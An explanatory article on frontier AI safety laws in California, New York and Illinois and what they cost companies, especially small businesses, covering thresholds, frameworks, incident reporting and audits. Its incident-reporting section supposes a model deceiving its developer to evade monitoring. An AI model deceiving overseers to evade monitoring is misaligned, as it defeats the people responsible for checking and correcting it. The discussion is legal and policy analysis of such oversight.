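# State frontier AI laws in the United States and the cost of compliance for small businesses

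## What a frontier AI bill is, and the small-business argument against it

State frontier AI laws are US state statutes that set safety and disclosure duties for the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted them, and Connecticut included a short frontier section in a much broader AI act in May 2026. Opponents object on constitutional, technical and economic grounds. Their economic objection is that the cost of compliance falls hardest on small businesses.

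A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad body of data, produces general-purpose output and adapts to many different tasks. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became California's law, gives roughly this definition. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models. The state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, a one followed by 26 zeros. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. Training at this scale costs companies hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the bill's author.

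A frontier developer is a person or company that trains such a model, or starts to. A deployer is a business that uses an AI system somebody else made, such as a staffing agency that screens applicants with rented software or a dentist whose website has a chatbot. Many startups fall between the two. Some build products on another company's model, while others adjust a published model with further training, which is called fine-tuning. Much of the dispute over small business is about these startups.

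States wrote frontier AI rules because Congress had not. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who wrote California's first frontier bill, made this case to a member of Congress who opposed the bill. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, pointed out that Congress had also passed no law on data privacy or net neutrality, and that California had stepped in on both. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of frontier rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows states still legislating without an overarching federal law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in September 2026. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, recount that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation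 in the summer of 2025.

### Two kinds of state AI bill

A frontier AI bill applies to the developers of the largest models and requires them to explain how they guard against catastrophe. Bills on the use of AI instead cover anyone who deploys an AI system in a setting that worries legislators, such as hiring, lending, medical care or conversation with children. The size of the model hardly matters under these bills, and often the size of the business doesn't either.

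Colorado has the best-known laws on the use of AI. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025) describes a Colorado act barring AI tools that make significant decisions about consumers with a discriminatory result, and setting fines of $20,000 a violation. The act exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees, but only from the duty to assess risks. In 2026 the state was writing rules for two newer acts, one on automated decisions and one on chatbots, with an effective date of January 1, 2027. South Carolina has a much narrower law on use, which makes licensed real estate professionals responsible for any work they produce with AI. That law covers estate agents who work alone, but a law about models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would not.

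Only a handful of state AI bills are frontier bills, but the public debate often fails to distinguish them from the rest. CSIS compares six state frontier bills, one of which is dead. Small-business advocates often cite the total number of state AI bills. S&P Global Market Intelligence reports about 1,370 introduced by July 10, 2025, and about 100 measures adopted in 38 states. Many of those bills extend existing law on intimate images and child abuse material to AI-generated images, and others regulate AI in particular industries such as insurance or health care.

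*CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a release from a technology trade association, groups Illinois's audit requirement for large frontier developers with bills on chatbots and digital replicas, and concludes of them all that inconsistent rules can raise compliance costs. The US Chamber of Commerce has separated frontier systems from other AI at least once. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) testified for the Chamber against a package of New York City bills because their definitions could cover customer-service and productivity software. Such tools, he wrote, "do not pose the same risks as frontier or high-impact AI systems." His objection is to laws on the use of AI, and it depends on a distinction that the bill counts leave out. What a Colorado employer spends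 on checking its hiring software is not, by itself, evidence of what a frontier law costs.

### SB 1047 and the narrower bills that followed

The small-business argument against frontier bills took its current form in California in 2024. Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 that February, and Phillips-Robins and Singer call it the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. The final version covered models that took 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that it also applied to anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying such a model.

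The bill would have placed heavy requirements on the developers it did cover. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. Companies renting out computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense.

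Startups and their investors quickly organized against the bill. The startup incubator Y Combinator sent legislators a letter backed by more than 140 technology companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The most detailed statement of the case is a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. The firm argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, since several in its own portfolio had raised more than that to train models. It noted that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed computing threshold would cover more companies over time. It said the bill could also reach companies that fine-tune models, because the draft set no minimum cost or compute for modified copies of a covered model.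 It added that a startup would need expensive outside counsel to write safety certifications under penalty of perjury, while a large software company already had lawyers on staff.

The complaint about modified copies was aimed at a draft, and the $10 million floor in the final bill addressed most of it. A startup that spent $200,000 fine-tuning a published model would have had no obligations under the final bill. The point about rich startups was valid but limited, because a company with $100 million to spend on a single training run is not a small business in the usual sense.

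Wiener answered that the bill did "not apply to startups or smaller companies." An earlier letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), said that he had amended the bill specifically to exclude them, and that a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury, which requires knowingly lying under oath. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* went further and argued that big technology companies opposed the bill because they were its targets. It also noted that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI. Those stakes don't refute anything in the letters, but they gave the most vocal advocates for small firms a financial interest in a large AI company.

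Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly for reasons different from the startups'. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. Although he worried about curtailing innovation, his central criticism would logically lead to a law that covers more companies, some of them small. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

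In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development and promised to keep working on legislation. Senator Wiener said in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments from industry are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

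Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had told reporters that SB 1047 might protect "Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The group's final report, in June 2025, favored transparency, incident reporting and outside assessment, and Wiener rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around it. The July version required large developers to publish a safety protocol and explain whether and how they handled catastrophic risk, but it did not prescribe the protocol's contents. It also replaced SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down with a requirement to disclose whether they could. The Assembly committee added a revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups."

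Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. CSIS describes the California and New York laws as much lighter than SB 1047, and says none of the newer bills includes that bill's shutdown requirement. Opposition decreased, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed SB 53 in committee, and the California Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. Many of the statements opponents use against today's laws were written about SB 1047, so it helps to check their dates.

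### The argument in four premises

Stated as strongly as its supporters would like, the small-business argument has four premises:

1. Obeying the law has a large cost, and the cost does not shrink with the size of the firm.
2. The law binds small firms, either directly or through the companies that supply their AI.
3. The cost is large enough to change what small firms do.
4. The gain in safer conduct by developers does not justify the cost.

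Premise 1 is the most intuitive, because reading the statute, writing the documents and keeping up with amendments takes about as long for a company of ten as for a company of ten thousand. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz had this in mind when he called SB 1047 a "regressive tax on AI innovation" in a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, since a regressive tax takes a larger share from those who have less. The head of the KC Tech Council, a Kansas City business group, made the same point to S&P Global Market Intelligence with the example of Garmin, the maker of fitness watches, which has an entire compliance team for data privacy and AI. Supporters of frontier bills partly concede the point, since a revenue threshold to spare startups makes sense only if compliance burdens them more. Both sides offered few numbers in 2024. The National Venture Capital Association's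 *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) put investment in California's AI startups at $159 billion since 2020 but gave no estimate of what compliance would cost one of them. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had not published a quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses either.

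The two sides disagree most over premise 2. Wiener and the safety groups say that thresholds keep small firms out, and if "binds" means legal duties, the text of a law can settle the matter. The premise is more interesting if it also covers effects that reach small firms through their suppliers. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, warned that SB 1047 would chill open-source development, limit startups' access to advanced models and push them toward proprietary ones. Andreessen Horowitz added that a startup might lose a model overnight if the attorney general ordered its developer to shut it down. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, objected to the RAISE Act on similar grounds, arguing that audit and transparency duties on foundation models would make it harder for startups to build their products. A firm exempt from every section of a statute can still face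 higher prices or fewer choices, depending on how the market responds.

Critics supporting premise 3 name several changes in behavior. The NVCA expected developers to move to other states or countries. The Connected Commerce Council, a small-business group, says in its 2026 campaign *AI at Work* that conflicting state rules divert resources from innovation to compliance. It also says that 53% of small businesses now use AI tools, which gives some idea of how many firms could be affected. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, feared that companies would withhold models from the state. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, she cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe. Wiener replied that people had also predicted an exodus before California's privacy law, and that such predictions had "consistently proven false." He offered no data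 for this, and his opponents had little beyond anecdote. Tomkowitz reports that a majority of small businesses in New York are concerned about implementing a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws. Their concern is a fair reason to look for an effect, but it doesn't show that any firm has moved or decided against buying a tool.

Premise 4 compares costs with benefits, so it depends partly on the other three premises. If hardly any small firm pays, a modest gain in safety is enough to justify the law. Andreessen Horowitz called the benefits of SB 1047 to California "essentially nil", arguing that federal law already makes it a crime to build a bioweapon or attack a computer network. Wiener argued that the leading developers had promised the White House, and again at a summit in Seoul, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that a law would hold them to it when leadership changed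 or competition tightened. If developers were already doing what the law asks, it costs them little and leaves them little to pass on to anyone, which weakens premises 1 and 2. But the law also changes little in that case, which supports premise 4. Supporters who tell legislators that the duties are light because companies already perform them therefore have to explain what the law is for. Wiener's explanation is that voluntary promises weaken over time, which can be checked against developers' later conduct.

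## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

The laws in California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording. Each requires a large frontier developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, report on every new model it releases, and tell the state about serious incidents. None sets a safety test that models must pass. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies ways to check their claims.

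The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, is the oldest of the three laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original article with one much closer to California's law. The 2025 bill's fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offense, no longer apply. The third law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

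Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue operates in all three states. It starts training a frontier model in February 2027, uses it internally from June and releases it in September.

### Registration before training

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register, but California does not. Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Section 18 of the Illinois act has the same rule from January 1, 2027. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contact people and, if the company is private, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The company files it with an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York and with the state's emergency management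 agency in Illinois. It renews the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the details change. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

Neither state's law sets the amount of the fee. Both laws divide the cost of administering them pro rata among the large frontier developers, but don't specify what the shares are proportional to. If, hypothetically, New York's office cost $5 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million. The fee is therefore a fixed cost for each company, and a second model doesn't raise it unless the state bases the shares on models. Developers below the revenue threshold don't pay the fee.

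### The frontier AI framework

The main document that all three laws require is a frontier AI framework, under section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code, section 1421(1) in New York and section 10(a) in Illinois, where the duty does not start until 2028. The laws list the same ten topics for the framework. These include how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The company must publish the framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

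The company decides what commitments to put in its framework, but must then follow them. The maximum fine for violating the framework is the same as for not publishing one.

The law gets most of its force from holding a company to its own commitments. This gives the company a reason to keep them vague, since vague commitments are harder to breach. New York's wording leaves slightly less room for vagueness. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require a description of how the company "approaches" each one. A company in all three states will probably write one document that meets New York's requirement.

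Writing the framework is close to a pure fixed cost, because one document covers all of the company's models. The work of following it grows with the number of models, because each new one has to go through the tests and safeguards the company promised in the framework.

The California Legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill after its September amendments, quotes a letter of support from Anthropic saying the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. For those companies, the cost the law adds is mostly legal review, though they also lose the freedom to drop a commitment quietly. A newcomer that crosses both thresholds without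 a framework would have to pay the full cost.

### Risk from internal use

From June the company's own engineers use the model, perhaps to write code or run experiments, before anyone outside has seen it. A report published at release comes too late to cover this stage, so lawmakers added a separate duty. Under section 22757.12(d), the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. New York (section 1422(2)) and Illinois (section 10(e)) impose the same duty, but there the regulator has to agree to a different schedule.

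All three states exempt these confidential summaries from public records requests. A company that fails to send one faces the ordinary fine. However, the duty covers a summary of "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to send. The framework partly closes this gap, because the company must explain in it how it assesses internal risk and must then do what it described.

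The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to this duty in a joint letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They called quarterly reporting unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the files. The security worry seems more serious. On the default schedule, a company in three states makes twelve filings a year, but the required contents are nearly identical, so one summary should usually work for all three. Using more than one powerful model internally doesn't add filings, but each of those models needs its own assessment.

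### Release and the transparency report

The company must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases the model to customers in September, under section 22757.12(c) in California, section 1421(3) in New York and section 10(c) in Illinois. The basic report would fit on a page and has seven items: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

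A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Illinois also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format. A company that already publishes a system card, the long technical document that usually accompanies a new model, can comply by including all of this in the card.

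The transparency report is the clearest example of a compliance cost that grows with the number of models. A company must write one for each new model and each substantially modified version of an old one. It has some control over how many reports it writes, because its own framework explains when it considers a modification substantial. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

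The basic report is also the main paperwork for a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue, such as a well-funded startup that has trained one very large model. Such a company must publish the seven items, which take a one-page form, but not the risk summaries. It breaks the law if it publishes nothing, but the civil penalties in all three statutes apply only to large frontier developers. This matters for the small-business argument because even the rare startup that trains a frontier model has little to file and faces no penalty under these acts for not filing it.

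All three laws (section 22757.12(e) in California, section 1421(4) in New York and section 10(f) in Illinois) also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It requires no filing. Its cost is the time lawyers spend checking what the company publishes, which grows with how much the company says about risk.

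### Reporting incidents

Suppose that on the morning of Monday, November 1, 2027, the company learns that its model has been deceiving it to evade monitoring. Section 22757.13(c) gives the company 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, so that report is due by November 16. Section 1422(3) in New York and section 15(c) in Illinois allow 72 hours from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If it had those facts on Monday morning, both reports are due by Thursday morning. The Illinois report goes to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

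In all three states, the incident report is a short form covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Noticing an incident and deciding whether it qualifies is harder, because the definition is narrow. It covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this leads to death or injury; loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury; and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Deception of the kind in the example counts even if it causes no harm, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If thieves copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under these sections.

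Earlier drafts of SB 53 defined incidents more broadly, and legislators narrowed some categories to events that actually cause harm. The trade groups still called the 15-day deadline inflexible because a company may not know all the facts by then, though it can amend its report later. The objection is stronger against New York and Illinois, where the deadline is three days. In practice, a company that operates in all three states has to meet the three-day deadline.

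All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face fines. The fixed cost is having someone who can recognize a reportable event and write it up within three days. The remaining cost depends on the number of incidents. Releasing more models raises the chance of an incident, but a company could release ten and never file a report. California and New York may also designate an equivalent federal reporting rule that developers can follow instead.

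### Whistleblower channels

Whistleblower protections in California (Labor Code sections 1107 to 1107.2) and Illinois (section 20 of the act) cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. It must notify them of their rights, either with a permanent notice in the workplace or in writing once a year.

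A large frontier developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and must share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except for any officer or director the report accuses.

California and Illinois enforce their whistleblower protections differently. An employee in California can sue and, if successful, recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The Illinois act omits those provisions and bars private lawsuits under it, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's amended article has no whistleblower section.

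The trade groups argued that California already protected employees who report illegal conduct, and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. Governor Newsom's working group had noted that a company can create a real danger by releasing a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so a rule that covers only illegal acts might not protect an employee who reported it. SB 53 now makes it a violation for a large developer to breach its own framework, which addresses much of that concern, but the separate protection for reporting dangers still covers risks that no framework mentions.

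Of these requirements, this one has the most clearly fixed cost. A notice, a reporting channel and a quarterly meeting cost about the same for a company with one model as for one with twenty. The amount of investigation depends on what employees report.

### Where the three laws differ

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
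| Who receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also to the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration and fees | None | Statement every two years; share of the state's costs | Statement every year; share of the state's costs |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes, with private lawsuits | None in the amended article | Yes, without private lawsuits under the act |
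| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine for a large frontier developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the office for registration | Attorney general; the agency for registration |

The New York dates come from the state's codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The fines are maximums, and all three laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation. For the smallest company the laws can reach, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of that revenue. The trade groups nonetheless complained that California could impose $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for a cure period of at least 60 days,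 which none of the three states granted.

New York's requirements may also expand without new legislation, because Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as on what a company does after an incident. California's agencies have much less discretion. The emergency office can write rules on which federal standards count as equivalent, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the Legislature has to enact them. California and Illinois have also barred their cities and counties from regulating frontier developers in this area, which prevents a patchwork of local rules, but New York's article has no such clause.

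### The dispute over audits

The Illinois audit is the largest difference in the table. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a significant new obligation "with no analog in California or New York law." Under section 10(d), a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

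The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company can require the review to take place on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Skipping the audit carries the same fine as the other violations.

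The auditor checks whether the company complies with section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe, so a company that follows a weak framework exactly should pass.

California came close to requiring audits first. SB 1047 would have required them, and SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but amendments dated September 5, 2025 removed the requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says this was done to "address opposition concerns" and lists the deletion with a dozen or so other concessions. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee also noted that the audit provision had matched the working group's emphasis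 on independent evaluation. So legislators gave up the audits as part of a bargain to pass the bill. The committee's analysis contains no estimate of what the audits would have cost and no finding that they wouldn't work.

New York's reasons for dropping the audit requirement are harder to establish. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), from a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that advocates pushed for audits in both the California and New York laws, but the provision "didn't survive" in either. It also says New York aligned its bill with California's. California's law had no audit requirement by then, which would explain why New York's 2026 rewrite doesn't contain one, but not why the state's legislators dropped the idea in the first place. Industry objections are the obvious candidate, since the startup group Engine had attacked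 the audit duty in RAISE, but that is a guess.

The audit provision survived in Illinois because its supporters negotiated over the details. According to Rewind 93.5's local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency. Legislators clarified who may audit, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, and they moved the start from 2027 to 2028. The delay gives the field about a year and a half to develop the auditing expertise the law will need, according to MultiState. OpenAI had by then endorsed the shared template as the basis for a national standard, so the industry was friendlier to this bill than it had been to SB 1047.

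The case for audits is mostly about enforcement. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but without an auditor, the state depends on what the company publishes and reports, and on what its employees are willing to disclose, to detect a violation. The case against audits is that a shortage of qualified auditors could make them an expensive formality. In November 2026, fourteen months before the first Illinois audits can begin, Ziosi supported the "verify" half of the California model but concluded that the state needed to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

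The audit is probably the most expensive requirement in the three laws after the safety work itself. Much of its cost is fixed, because the auditor examines the company's framework and controls once a year regardless of how many models it has. Some of the cost grows with each release, because every new model adds a transparency report and a set of assessments to check. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue do not have to pay for an audit, so the requirement can affect a small business only through the prices or choices its suppliers offer.

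### Pending bills and proposals for 2027

Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 had not become law by late October 2026. *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison that the American Enterprise Institute published on October 22, 2026, lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier oversight legislation. The Michigan and Massachusetts bills belong to two-year sessions that end around the turn of the year, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them unless they pass in the final weeks.

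California's plans for 2027 are much more ambitious. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards, emergency shutdown authority for the state and a cap on recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). His term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

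Legislators introduced two such bills on December 7, the first day of the new session, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large frontier developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require independently verified monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers. It would also let the state limit the computing power used for frontier research.

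These bills would change the kind of cost as well as the amount. Under SB 53, a company mostly pays to write documents and follow its own plan. Under AB 1, it would have to complete an assessment for every model before using it, and a suspension order could cost far more than any filing. The order would also affect businesses with products built on the suspended model, a risk Andreessen Horowitz warned of in 2024. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. California's legislators are already working on requirements that go further, and compliance cost estimates based on SB 53 would not apply to them.

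## Who is covered: the computing and revenue thresholds

Under these laws, a company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer, and has to comply with every requirement, if it also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the requirements apply only to companies that meet both thresholds, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

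The computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Gluck writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

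The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from AI, and adds the revenue of its affiliates. A money-losing laboratory inside a large technology group therefore counts as a large developer, and a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would too. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a company that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing stays below the threshold.

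### What it costs to reach 10^26 operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb: six operations for each parameter and each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. For every token in the training data, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data, this gives

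6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the line. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters go into the formula.

A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $110 million in chip rental, assuming for illustration that each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. That speed is about half the peak rating of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The run would take 2 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 56 million chip-hours, which is about three months on a cluster of 25,000 chips. The cost would double if the chips did half as much useful work per second or rented for $4 an hour. Senator Wiener's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars is higher, but this calculation leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

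Crossing the computing threshold will probably become cheaper, because the definition counts operations regardless of their precision, and chips perform 8-bit arithmetic faster than 16-bit arithmetic. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov says 8-bit arithmetic is usually twice as fast, and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. At twice the speed, the same run would cost about $55 million. That is still far beyond the budget of an ordinary small business, so such a business would not cross the threshold by accident.

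### Companies near the thresholds

A startup that has raised $1 billion, spends $150 million on a training run and has $40 million in revenue would be a frontier developer but not a large one. All three states would still require it to publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois would also apply their whistleblower rules to it. It would not need a framework, registration or audit, and it would face no fines under these acts.

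Guides to the California law disagree about what it requires of developers that reach only the computing threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers, but the section that Gluck reproduces applies to any "frontier developer." Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists summaries of catastrophic risk assessments among the contents of every developer's transparency report. The California Assembly's bill analysis instead says that these developers must publish "a high-level transparency report." The difference matters to a startup because it can fill in a one-page form in an afternoon but needs specialists for a risk assessment.

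A small firm that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is harder to classify. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a trillion-parameter model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a firm with twelve employees fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of legal documents. By the same formula, the firm's own training takes 6 × 10^20 operations, or about 330 chip-hours, which costs less than $700. This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold for a frontier developer. But the definition adds the computing used for later modifications to that of the original run, so the modified model's total is above the threshold. On a literal reading, the firm might have trained a frontier model.

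The rule probably adds up only each developer's own work. The Assembly's analysis refers to developers who themselves "reach the compute threshold," and legislators said repeatedly that they wanted to spare startups. Still, SB 1047, the stricter bill that startups fought, was clearer on this point. Under that bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned model unless the firm fine-tuning it spent more than $10 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, as Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*. SB 53 has no such thresholds for fine-tuning, so it leaves small fine-tuners with less certainty.

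Even on the literal reading, the firm would only have to produce a one-page report and give notice of any serious incident, and it would face no fine. The problem was also mostly hypothetical when California passed the law. Singer and Phillips-Robins report that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, were below the threshold in October 2025.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research, while California has no similar exemption, as Gluck points out. Few university laboratories could spend $110 million on one training run. One that did might face the full set of duties in California, because many research universities take in more than $500 million a year if tuition and grants count as gross revenue.

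Some companies only use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. They don't train models, so they are not frontier developers, whatever their revenue. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that answers customers through an API has no duties under these laws, and neither does the staffing agency with rented screening software or the dentist with a chatbot. Heavy use doesn't change this, because the threshold counts only the computing used to train a model.

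### Which developers are thought to be covered

New York's regulator will publish a list of the large frontier developers that register with it, but registration starts only in January 2027. Until then, outsiders have to rely on estimates and companies' own statements.

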